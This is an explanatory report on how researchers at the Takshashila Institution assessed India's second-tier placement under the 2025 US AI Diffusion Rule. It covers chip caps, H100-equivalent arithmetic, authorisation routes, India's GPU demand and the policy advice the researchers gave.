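# The Takshashila Institution on India's place in the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

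## The rule, India's tier and the Takshashila texts

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that sorted countries into three groups and set how freely each could buy advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued it in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. India was in the middle group, commonly called Tier 2, which could import these chips only within limits or by authorisation. Most of the rule never applied. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

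Researchers at the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bengaluru, followed the rule from its first week. They worked out how many chips India could have bought under it, advised the Indian government on how to respond, and welcomed the rule's end. In 2026 the institute's deputy director, Pranay Kotasthane, returned to the rule when he considered where India's interests lie in the US debate over selling chips to China.

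### Why chips gave Washington a lever

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers find these numbers through training, in which they repeatedly run data through the model, measure how good the outputs are and adjust the weights. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is based on this need for chips. The Bureau noted that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. It treated the number of operations used in training as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, while acknowledging that better measures might emerge.

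Very few companies can produce the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the ones most developers want, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. The most advanced production lines need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot buy. As a result, according to *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (Kotasthane, 2026), China's main chipmaker, SMIC, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation while TSMC has moved to 3 nanometres and beyond. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the software most engineers use to program its chips, so a buyer who changes supplier must also change tools.

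Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with US technology. The rule for advanced chips had previously covered shipments to listed groups of countries. In January 2025 BIS replaced the list with "worldwide", so a processor made in Taiwan and sold to a data centre in Mumbai came under US licensing.

Industry critics and US officials disagreed about how strong a lever this was. The critics argued that Chinese suppliers would take the business. WebJosh's *What is U.S.’s new rule for exporting AI chips?*, a reposted news explainer, quoted an Oracle executive who argued that a customer with weaker chips can reach the same performance by using more of them, and that Huawei would sell them cheaply. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) reported US officials' response that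 there was no evidence China could export AI chips in large numbers, and that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips. The officials probably had the better case for the near term, since China could not yet meet its own demand.

Takshashila's researchers accepted that the chokepoint existed but doubted it would last. *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* (May 2025) put Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second and Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 2,250 trillion, a gap of five to eight times. It also pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had needed only a fraction of the computing power behind OpenAI's leading models. If good engineering can replace some of the chips, limiting chips restricts AI capability less than the drafters' use of chips as a proxy for it implies.

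### What the rule did

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later BIS extended the controls to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because officials feared that Chinese firms were renting computing power there or buying chips through shell companies. Buyers in those countries then needed licences, which required long negotiations. G42, an Emirati technology company, got Nvidia chips only after months of talks in which it divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials concluded that they could not negotiate such deals one by one across the world, and they designed the Diffusion Rule to replace much of this bargaining with a standard procedure.

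BIS gave three reasons of national interest. First, exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, raises the risk that an adversary will steal or divert them. Second, the economic benefits of AI depend on trustworthy buyers abroad getting chips in quantity. Third, the United States has to keep its lead, which may require American companies to have data centres overseas. The first reason is in tension with the other two, and much of the rule's complexity comes from trying to serve all three. The White House put the commercial aim more bluntly in a fact sheet issued the same day, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails."

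BIS required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any destination, then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for different places. Commentators call the resulting groups "tiers", but the regulation itself uses lists of destinations. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likened the three tiers to first class, coach and no ticket.

The first tier held the United States and 18 close allies and partners. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies there could generally buy chips without a licence. The White House wrote that "no restrictions" applied to these sales, which is nearly right, but the buyer still had to certify that it would not pass the chips on or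 rent them out for frontier training to companies from elsewhere. The exemption depended on headquarters as well as location, so a data centre in Germany whose ultimate parent was Indian could not use it.

The third tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS kept its existing strict controls on this tier.

Every other country was in Tier 2. Buyers there could buy small quantities of chips without a licence and larger quantities up to a national ceiling. Companies that passed a security review could buy well above that ceiling.

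The rule also controlled the weights of the most capable models, which BIS had not done before. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards more easily than someone who uses it through a website. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published them) if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. No model met that threshold in January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. BIS would by default deny licence applications for destinations outside the first tier.

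The controls on model weights would still have left India several ways to use American models. A company from the first tier could store controlled weights in an Indian data centre if it followed required security measures, so an American cloud provider could serve Indian customers from within India. BIS placed no new restriction on using a model through an application or an API. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it let the threshold for closed models rise as the best open ones improved. The burden would have fallen on an Indian company that wanted its own copy of a leading American model.

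The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, on 15 January. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 for some of the security requirements on data centres. The Takshashila paper of May 2025 gave 15 May as the day the rule "was to come into force", which is slightly imprecise. Before that date, the rule was already law, companies could use some of its exemptions, and chips licensed for export counted towards the national ceilings. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two start dates for that count, 13 January in the rule's text and 1 January on its web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. That web page gives precedence to the Federal Register.

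### Counting in H100s

BIS set its limits in computing power, since a ceiling on the number of chips would have loosened with every new generation. Its unit is total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, one takes the trillions of operations it can perform each second and multiplies by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models when officials were drafting the rule, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

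990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The worldwide licence requirement began at 4,800 TPP, or lower for very dense chips, so the H100 was far above the line.

Most accounts of the rule convert TPP into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The ceiling for a Tier 2 country was 790,000,000 TPP through 2027. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is 50,000 H100-equivalents, the figure in the White House fact sheet and in nearly all the Indian commentary.

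A stronger chip uses up the allowance faster. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 …*, estimated that Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.2 times the TPP of an H100. Their colleagues later quoted 2,250 trillion operations for Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, which would put the ratio nearer 2.3. A company importing 1,000 B200s would therefore have used up about 2,200 to 2,300 H100-equivalents. TPP does not account for a chip's memory or the speed of the links between chips, both of which are important in training, so two clusters with the same TPP can differ in capability.

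### India outside the first tier

India had reason to expect a better tier. It was working with the United States on advanced technology through the bilateral Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), and it belonged to the Quad, whose other members, the United States, Japan and Australia, were all in the first tier. On the day the rule was announced, Carnegie Endowment analysts called India "a key Asian partner" and warned that countries in its position might see the rule as coercion. Three months later, another Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis found that the placement limited India's ability to obtain computing power from the United States, when the two governments had just begun a new technology partnership called TRUST.

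BIS named two tests for the first tier. The government had to have measures to keep advanced technology from being diverted, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security interests it shared with the United States. BIS did not say which test each excluded country had failed, so any account of why India missed the list is inference.

India shared Tier 2 with most of the world, including Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. The Carnegie analysts counted "almost two dozen" NATO members there, but comparing the list with NATO's 32 members gives 19, including Poland and Portugal. A mutual defence treaty with the United States was not enough to put a country in the first tier, which makes it harder to read India's placement as a judgement on India in particular.

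### Takshashila and its texts

Takshashila's work on the rule comes mostly from its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, which Kotasthane chairs. According to its page, the programme studies the geopolitics of technology "from an Indian national interest perspective". Its main subjects include semiconductors, AI and open technology (software, hardware designs and standards that anyone may use). The programme recommends open technology as a route to strategic autonomy, India's aim of keeping its choices free from control by any one foreign power. It already favoured open technology before the Diffusion Rule, and this helps to explain the advice that followed.

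"Understanding US' New Framework for AI Diffusion", by Ashwin Prasad Rao and Satya Sahu, was the first text to come out, appearing within days, on 16 January 2025, in the institute's technology newsletter, Technopolitik. According to its subtitle, it assesses the consequences for India. Kotasthane spoke to the press the same month. In the explainer that WebJosh reposted, he said that big Indian data centres wanting advanced chips might need to apply for validated end user status, which is advance clearance from BIS.

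Sahu and Rao followed with a post on 31 January. Its title is the question of whether India was limited to 50,000 advanced chips, and they answered no. The post explains the mechanics of the rule in more detail than any other Takshashila text, and it largely presents the rule as something India could work within.

A more pessimistic reading appeared in The Hindu in February. Takshashila's web page for the article, *Implications of the AI Diffusion Framework*, credits it to Prasad, but the byline should be treated with some caution because the page's blurb is about reusable rockets and plainly belongs to another piece. According to the summary in *Implications of the AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) by Vision IAS, a company that coaches candidates for India's civil service examinations, the article warned that the rule would discourage American AI companies from investing in India and erode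 the partnership between the two countries.

In the paper of 20 May 2025, published a week after the rescission was announced, Bharath Reddy, Rijesh Panicker, Kotasthane and Ashwin Prasad (who also signs as Ashwin Prasad Rao) called the repeal a positive development for India's strategic autonomy. Prasad, Reddy and Panicker were more guarded in *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*, published in The Hindu in June, where they expected American controls on AI to persist in other forms.

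Kotasthane's issue brief of April 2026 is mainly about China. It argues that India gains from having several competing AI ecosystems, including the Chinese one, and cites the Diffusion Rule as an example of how unreliable American supply can be. Kotasthane writes that the rule "would have capped India's chip imports at 50,000 H100-equivalents" through 2027, which is the reading Sahu and Rao had set out to correct fifteen months earlier.

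"Takshashila's position" is shorthand for the views of individual researchers. The institute's blog, which published both the 31 January post and the 20 May paper, is labelled "Individual standpoints on important policy issues from the researchers", and no one author signed every text. Sahu signed only the two January pieces, and Kotasthane signed neither. Rao, who works in the institute's programme on military technology and outer space, had no part in the 2026 brief. Differences between the earlier and later texts may reflect either a change of mind or a change of author.

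## How many chips India could have bought

Sahu and Rao answered no to the question in their title because the figure of 50,000 came from the country cap, which covered only chips that BIS licensed order by order. Chips bought through other routes did not count towards the cap. Their post lists four routes: authorisation as a national validated end user, licences under the cap, an exemption for small orders, and an older scheme called general validated end user authorisation.

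### National validated end users

Sahu and Rao considered this the main route for Indian companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would vet a company once and then let it import chips for its data centres up to a limit that rose over time. The post gives that limit as 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027. These are year-end figures, as BIS set the limit by the quarter, starting at about 40,000 in early 2025. The limit applied to the total a company could hold in a country, so each year's figure includes chips imported in earlier years.

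Each company had its own limit, and BIS stated that several could operate in one country, so India as a whole had no ceiling on this route. Five authorised companies, for example, could together have held 500,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The economist Ajay Shah missed the lack of a national ceiling in *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected*, where he wrote that India's data-centre builders "put together" faced a limit of 100,000 chips a year.

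Sahu and Rao compared the 2027 limit with two American clusters. They put xAI's Colossus at 100,000 H100s, so an Indian company could have built a cluster three times as large. Colossus had 100,000 when it launched in 2024, but xAI was already doubling it. They also wrote that Meta's Llama 3 training cluster used 350,000 H100s. Meta planned to own roughly that many by the end of 2024 for all its work, and trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000. The post gives the total for 350,000 chips at 990 trillion operations per second each as 346.5 billion trillion, but the correct figure is 346.5 million trillion.

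The comparison with Colossus also sets a 2027 limit against a machine from 2024. BIS set the limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. If its forecast was right, an Indian company at its limit in 2027 would have been about a year behind the leaders.

To get the higher limit, a company had to accept extensive US supervision. Its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the security level that the US government requires of cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited assessor had to certify this every year. The server areas could not have windows. Twice a year the company had to send BIS an inventory of its chips and a list of its customers, and BIS could inspect its records on site. The company also had to show that the chips were still in India, which BIS suggested doing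 by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

Another condition required a company to end its dependence on advanced AI chips and certain networking equipment from Chinese suppliers, and on equipment that US regulators had listed as a telecoms security risk. This was narrower than the supply-chain independence from countries like China that Sahu and Rao described. A Chinese cooling system, for example, would not by itself have disqualified a company. The company did have to disclose joint ventures with Chinese firms and most Chinese shareholdings.

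The post leaves out a restriction on how companies could use the chips. An Indian company with national validated end user status could have owned 320,000 H100-equivalents, but it would have needed BIS's permission to train a closed model above the rule's threshold in India. It could have trained open-weight models freely and run finished models for its customers.

Sahu and Rao thought it "implausible" that BIS would approve any company without assurances from New Delhi. The rule is inconsistent on this point. In the section on applications, BIS wrote that the United States might seek such assurances. In the attached guidelines, it made companies eligible only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement", and it could revoke their status if either government ended the arrangement. India's record on re-exports would probably have come up in any talks. Shah mentioned reports that an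 Indian company had imported 1,100 Nvidia chips from Malaysia and sold them on to Russia for $300 million. (At the $25,000 a chip he quotes, these must have been whole servers.)

### Licences, small orders and the general scheme

A company without this status could apply for a licence for each order. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for India reached the country cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, and would then refuse. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count towards the cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that chips too weak for the worldwide controls, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count either. BIS could double the cap to 100,000 if New Delhi gave assurances that it would protect the chips.

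Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year, so companies would have found it hard to reserve part of the cap for later. Sahu and Rao worried that converting between chip types would require real-time tracking that the Indian government lacked the capacity to do. But BIS planned to keep the national count itself, using the purchase orders, and to publish the running total.

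The exemption for small orders let each buyer import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, worth about $42 million at Shah's price. Sahu and Rao presented it as an exemption for non-frontier work such as drug discovery, but BIS wrote no such condition into the text and relied on the quantity being too small to train a leading model. The exporter had to sell directly to the buyer, and companies under one parent shared a single allowance. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from a defence think tank in New Delhi, noted that these imports did not count towards the country cap. A hundred unrelated Indian buyers could therefore have imported about 170,000 H100s a year.

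The general scheme dates from 2007 and covers goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS kept it in the revised regulation, although Sahu and Rao wrote that the framework did not explicitly address it, and named two eligible destinations, China and India. MP-IDSA took the pairing with China as a sign of continuing American caution about India. Sahu and Rao were right that the scheme's standing was unclear, because BIS did not explain how AI chip imports under it would relate to the new limits, and no company could sensibly have planned a large data centre around it.

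### From H100s to B200s

How many B200s fitted within each limit depends on the chip's TPP. If the 2,250 trillion operations per second that the Takshashila Institution gave for Blackwell chips is the B200's speed on 16-bit numbers, then:

2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP for each B200

At the end of 2025 a national validated end user could hold 1,582,500,000 TPP, which is 100,000 H100s. Dividing by 36,000 gives about 44,000 B200s. Sahu and Rao arrived at 43,500, which is 100,000 divided by 2.3. The ratio of 2.2 printed in their post would give about 45,500. The same conversion turns the country cap into about 22,000 B200s:

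790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 22,000

| Limit | Million TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap through 2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 119,000 |
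| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 141,000 |

By this measure, 22,000 B200s have as much computing power as 50,000 H100s, so the lower number of B200s is not a tighter limit. The country cap would have tightened over time because BIS had fixed it until the end of 2027 while demand for computing power was growing.

MP-IDSA argued for a stricter count, reading BIS's formula as requiring the highest speed a manufacturer claims. Nvidia advertises a second, higher speed for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second, for calculations in which the chip can skip unnecessary data. At that speed, an H100 counts as 31,664 TPP, and the country cap falls to about 25,000 H100s. US officials evidently did not count this way, because the White House fact sheet put the cap at 50,000.

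### American cloud companies in India

Sahu and Rao's list omits universal validated end user status, which was open to companies based in the United States or another Tier 1 country. With a single authorisation, a company such as Microsoft or Google could have built data centres in India and almost any other country, giving BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could place no more than a quarter outside Tier 1 countries and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

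A company that owned a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in India under the 7% limit, more than the whole country cap. These chips would not have counted towards the cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips. Shah estimated that this route would bring India more than 7,000 chips a year from each of the top firms, assuming each added over 100,000 a year worldwide. But the 7% limit applied to all the chips a company owned, not just those it added that year, so a company with few chips in India could have expanded there much faster. India would have had to compete with other Tier 2 countries for these chips, because a company that put 7% in each of three Tier 2 countries would have had only four of its 25 percentage points left for all the others.

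According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials wanted American cloud providers to control access to AI in countries like India. An Indian start-up could have rented chips in Mumbai from one of these providers, and such chips were probably the easiest for India to get. The post left them out, so it underestimated how much computing power could have reached India.

### Would the limits have bound?

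The Takshashila paper of May 2025 described the caps as "far higher than the current demand" and concluded that India could have had all the chips it wanted for the next few years. Many others agreed about current demand. MP-IDSA judged that most Tier 2 countries needed less than their limits, and Shah called the limits large compared with present usage. In January 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that offers subsidised computing power, was aiming for only 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100.

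The limits were less likely to be enough for the next few years. At a Carnegie India meeting of Indian and American officials, companies and experts on 10 April 2025, an executive from a US chip firm predicted that India would soon breach the 50,000 cap. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty 2025) gives two reasons. Demand was growing for next-generation chips to run models and AI agents at scale, and the limit for those chips would be roughly 17,000. The 7% ceiling could also affect the plans of American cloud companies that already had a large presence in India.

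The figure of 17,000 is plausible, since it implies a chip with nearly three times the TPP of an H100, somewhat stronger than a B200. But the executive's firm stood to gain from a looser rule, and the prediction about the 50,000 cap doesn't account for the ways around it. The claim about the 7% ceiling is hard to check because cloud companies don't generally publish how many chips they have in each country.

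The IndiaAI Mission soon outgrew its early targets. By June 2025 it had approved the purchase of 34,333 GPUs, of which providers had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. In February 2026 Elets eGov described plans for a total of 58,000. A minister told parliament in March that the mission had "onboarded" 38,231, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). An undated trade report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, puts the total at 62,000 and the eventual goal at 200,000, but the government's Digital India site still gave "more than 38 thousand" in November 2026. The total is probably between 38,000 and 62,000, and some of those chips may not be running yet.

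These totals mix different chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Nvidia, Intel, AMD, AWS and Google as suppliers to the 14 companies that had won bids by October. If all the chips were H100s, 38,000 would take up about three-quarters of the country cap and 62,000 would exceed it. Under the exemption for small orders, 14 unrelated companies could have imported nearly 48,000 H100s over 2025 and 2026, so the mission could probably have reached even 62,000 H100s by using both the cap and the exemption. But 62,000 B200s count as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and to reach that the mission would have needed either the doubled cap that came with government assurances or national validated end user status for some of the companies.

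Private plans are larger. Compute Forecast's *Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race* reports that Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, plans to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi. Even if these were H100s, that one project would need almost twice the country cap. If they were B200s, it would need 3.42 billion TPP, more than four times the cap. A national validated end user could have held 3.48 billion TPP in the third quarter of 2026, so the project would just have fitted within that limit.

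The country cap would therefore probably have limited India's largest builders by 2026 or 2027 if they had followed their plans. The Takshashila paper was right about demand in May 2025, but its forecast for the following years would have held only if BIS had authorised those builders. Under the rule's guidelines, that required an agreement between the Indian and US governments.

The cap would have affected subsidised users in India much less. By August 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had granted 9.3 million hours of GPU time to 237 projects, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). About 1,060 GPUs running non-stop for a year, under 3% of the 38,231 the minister had announced, could supply all of it. Business Standard reported that the companies providing the chips are likely to sell capacity to global firms as well. Some of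 the demand for chips under the cap would therefore have come from outside India.

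## What second-tier status meant and what India was urged to do

Kotasthane initially thought the limits on chips mattered less than India's place in the ranking. In January 2025 he told The Hindu that the rule did "not seem to be a big deal", according to the Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in The Hindu*. The "bigger story", he said, was that India was not among the trusted allies and partners, "probably because of the leakages of chips to Russia". He told MediaNama, an Indian technology news site, that the rule "places countries into different clubs" and that he expected it to increase friction in India's trade, according to the institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in MediaNama*.

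### The Russia explanation

Kotasthane was probably thinking of the case Shah mentioned, in which an Indian company reportedly resold what were probably 1,100 Nvidia servers to Russia. A standard Nvidia training server holds eight chips, so the company may have shipped about 8,800 chips, roughly five times what one buyer could have imported in a year under the rule's exemption for small orders. Shah wrote that such events had alarmed the American side. He advised the Indian state to block leaks to Russia, China and Iran so that more Indian firms could win authorisation.

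The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not give this reason in the rule, whose example of diversion is Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Still, one of the rule's two tests for the first tier was whether a government had measures to stop diversion, and a shipment of this size would have counted against India. Kotasthane's inference is reasonable, but it can't be the whole explanation, because leaks to Russia probably don't explain why Poland was also left out.

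India's place in Tier 2 may simply have followed from its older status in US export policy. A 2026 article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, traces that status to 2016, when Washington named India a "Major Defense Partner". Two years later India gained licence-free access to many military and dual-use goods, but it still ranked below formal allies such as Australia and the United Kingdom, which get licences faster and for more sensitive technology.

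Sahu and Rao warned that Washington might in future impose more restrictions if Indian companies re-exported chips to Russia. Whichever explanation is right, stricter Indian policing of re-exports would have helped. But although BIS described how a Tier 2 country could double its cap, it set out no similar procedure for joining the first tier.

### Costs beyond the chip count

Even if the limits were no great problem, Tier 2 status could hurt India in several indirect ways, according to the Takshashila Institution's May 2025 paper. The first concerned global capability centres, the Indian offices where multinationals do much of their technology, finance and research work. These centres might be refused chips once India reached its threshold, or might need permission to buy them. Companies would then prefer first-tier countries for their most advanced work, and India would lose talent and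 investment. The paper gives no figures for this and names no company that had changed its plans.

The fear that multinationals' Indian offices would be refused licences looks overstated. BIS intended to presume approval for buyers headquartered in the first tier, and to refuse licences above the cap only for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent was elsewhere. An American bank's office in Bengaluru would have needed a licence for a large order, but would probably have got one even after India reached its cap. The fear would have been justified if BIS had treated the bank's Indian subsidiary as a company headquartered in India. Indian companies had more reason to worry, because BIS planned to count all chips licensed to a country towards its cap, and multinationals' orders could have used up part of India's.

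Shah thought the rule would make no important difference to India's main growth industry. India exported $341 billion of services in 2023-24, and its IT services exports had been growing at about 9% a year after inflation. He argued that a bank such as JP Morgan would install its AI chips in the United States or elsewhere, and its Indian staff and contractors would connect to them remotely. BIS put no new limits on this remote use. The argument is convincing for most outsourced work but less so for research teams that need their own hardware.

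The claim about talent had some basis, though talent would more likely have moved from Indian companies to foreign ones than from India to other countries. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. BIS waived the licence requirement for model weights when that person worked for a company from a first-tier country. An Indian engineer could therefore have worked with the weights of a leading American model as an employee of its developer, possibly in Bengaluru, while an Indian company would have struggled to get the same weights.

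The claim about investment has the best support in the rule. American cloud companies with universal validated end user status had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in first-tier countries, and MP-IDSA expected large clusters to concentrate there. But the rule would have been one of several deterrents to building in India. CSIS pointed to cheap power, few infrastructure hurdles and financial incentives as other factors in where companies build. Participants at the Carnegie India meeting of April 2025 complained of unreliable electricity, slow approvals, taxes and telecoms licensing, according to Chaudhuri and Mohanty.

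Indian data-centre companies faced a less predictable approval process than their American rivals, a disadvantage the May paper does not discuss. BIS promised to decide complete applications from American and other first-tier companies within 30 days and to add no further conditions. It set no such deadline for national validated end users, the route open to Indian companies, and could impose extra requirements depending on the country. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission* names Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E Networks as firms that could fall behind American rivals, though it wrongly describes the three-year cap of 50,000 chips as annual.

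BIS restricted rentals of computing power only if they were large enough to train a closed model above the rule's threshold, which no model had reached. Some Indian commentary overstated this restriction. The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules* describes a "blanket ban" on renting computing power from first-tier companies, which would have stopped Indian firms from developing models in those companies' data centres.

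### Authorisations and assurances

Sahu and Rao ended their post of 31 January with a paragraph of advice, which they called "a rough path forward". They said New Delhi should start by seeking national validated end user status for "strategic AI projects", which would let India show Washington that it was a reliable partner. The company that owned the chips would have to apply, and any other company operating them would need its own authorisation. The government would choose which projects to support and reach the agreement with Washington that their eligibility depended on.

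Sahu and Rao did not say which projects were strategic. If they meant work for the state, this route was a poor fit. BIS required authorised companies to have no ties to "military end users", and counted research agreements as ties. The condition made no exception for a country's own forces so, read literally, it could have excluded an Indian company with defence research contracts. BIS could also name military and intelligence bodies that the company must not serve, and it prohibited uses that enabled censorship or unlawful surveillance. Kotasthane had told The Hindu that authorised Indian companies could use the chips for military purposes other than nuclear ones. MP-IDSA describes a similar allowance, for "limited military applications", under the older general scheme, which was separate from the authorisation for data centres.

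Seeking the authorisation would have made more sense for large commercial data centres, which needed the higher limits and had less to hide from American inspectors. Smaller government projects, including the IndiaAI Mission's first purchases, could have used ordinary licences.

Sahu and Rao also urged New Delhi to negotiate government assurances through iCET, the 2023 US-India technology initiative, and through the Quad. They expected Washington to ask for commitments on cybersecurity and foreign policy. The rule mentions a commitment to protect the chips in a way "consistent with U.S. national security interests", which could mean much the same. MP-IDSA thought any increase in a country's chip allowance would depend on how closely it aligned its security policy and export controls with those of the United States. An Indian company could start the process itself by applying for more chips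 than the cap allowed and naming the officials in New Delhi whom Washington should contact.

The bilateral channel was the right one because BIS wanted an arrangement between the buyer's government and the United States. The Quad had less to offer because Japan and Australia could speak up for India but could not give assurances on its behalf. Their companies also needed BIS's permission to transfer their own chips.

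### Meeting American security standards

Indian companies would have to meet US security standards to get these authorisations. Sahu and Rao wanted the government to help companies invest in compliance. They noted that the FedRAMP High standard was routine for the largest American cloud companies but could strain smaller Indian operators. They did not estimate the cost or say what form the help should take.

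Each data centre had to pass the yearly FedRAMP assessment and have either guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. Companies had to vet staff and could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese or Russian government. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* judged the burden on data centres significant. Many of these costs don't depend much on the size of a data centre, so without subsidies they would have favoured India's conglomerates over its start-ups.

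Sahu and Rao also warned that leaving Chinese supply chains could complicate partnerships in other parts of the Indian economy. The condition on suppliers was narrower than they suggested, but another condition, which they did not mention, strengthens their warning. BIS required an authorised company and its parents and subsidiaries to follow US outbound investment rules as if they were American. Those rules restrict investment in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology and AI. An Indian conglomerate that wanted a larger data centre would have had to accept these restrictions across the whole group.

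### Could RISC-V replace Nvidia?

For the long term, Sahu and Rao advised India to "lay the foundations for seriously exploring" open hardware such as RISC-V. RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic operations that a processor can carry out and that programmers build software on. Chip designers need permission from Intel and Arm to use the most widely used instruction sets, which those companies control, but anyone can use RISC-V without paying a licence fee. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley developed it, and a non-profit in Switzerland manages it.

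Takshashila's earlier article, *A Potential Strategy to Navigate a Fractured RISC-V Ecosystem*, made a fuller case for the open RISC-V standard. It was written when Washington seemed to be considering controls on the technology. India already had a government programme for RISC-V processors, and IIT Madras had designed one called Shakti. The article called for more public money, partnerships with Europe, Japan and South Korea, and Indian lobbying to keep the standard open. It also acknowledged that Washington could still exert control through American members of the standard's governing body, such as Google and Nvidia, through patents on extensions to the instruction set, and through the factories that make the chips.

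The most serious problem is that BIS's jurisdiction extended to advanced chips from TSMC's factories. BIS defined controlled chips by their total computing power and how densely it was packed, regardless of instruction set. If an Indian company had designed a RISC-V chip as powerful as the H100 and had TSMC manufacture it, the company would have needed American permission, or one of the rule's exemptions, to bring the chip home. One exemption covered chips imported for development and production, but it did not allow anyone to train AI models on them.

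An instruction set is also only a small part of what Nvidia sells. A competitor would need fast memory, fast links between chips and a substitute for Nvidia's CUDA software. RISC-V was a long way from this. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* found that its early uses were in embedded systems, the small processors inside other devices, and described AI as a potential application. India's work had a similar focus. *India Paves Dual RISC-V Tracks with C-DAC and Startup Silicon* (Razdan, December 2025) described a state-funded processor project alongside start-ups designing chips for embedded and connected devices.

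India has little formal influence in the organisation that manages the standard. CSIS counted 24 premier members, none of them Indian. Twelve were Chinese, nine were American, and Taiwan, Brazil and Spain had one each.

RISC-V could not have replaced Nvidia's products in the time the rule lasted, and Sahu and Rao did not claim it could. MP-IDSA judged India to be years behind the leading countries in making GPUs, and in its May 2025 paper Takshashila considered it highly unlikely that India could catch up quickly on its own. RISC-V made more sense as a way to train chip designers and reduce licence fees for simpler products.

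Software is a nearer-term way to reduce dependence. According to Just Security, Indian defence technology firms are building "chip-agnostic" systems that can run on older or domestically made processors, to avoid being tied to Nvidia. The article names none of these firms, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is. Such software also suits small, specialised models better than the largest ones.

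### Alignment and strategic autonomy

Sahu and Rao saw that their short-term advice would increase India's dependence on the United States. They wrote that companies that built data centres under the authorisation would "entrench themselves in the U.S.-led ecosystem" and find it costly and impractical to move to alternatives such as Huawei's. They did not say how this dependence fitted with strategic autonomy, which is central to their institute's work.

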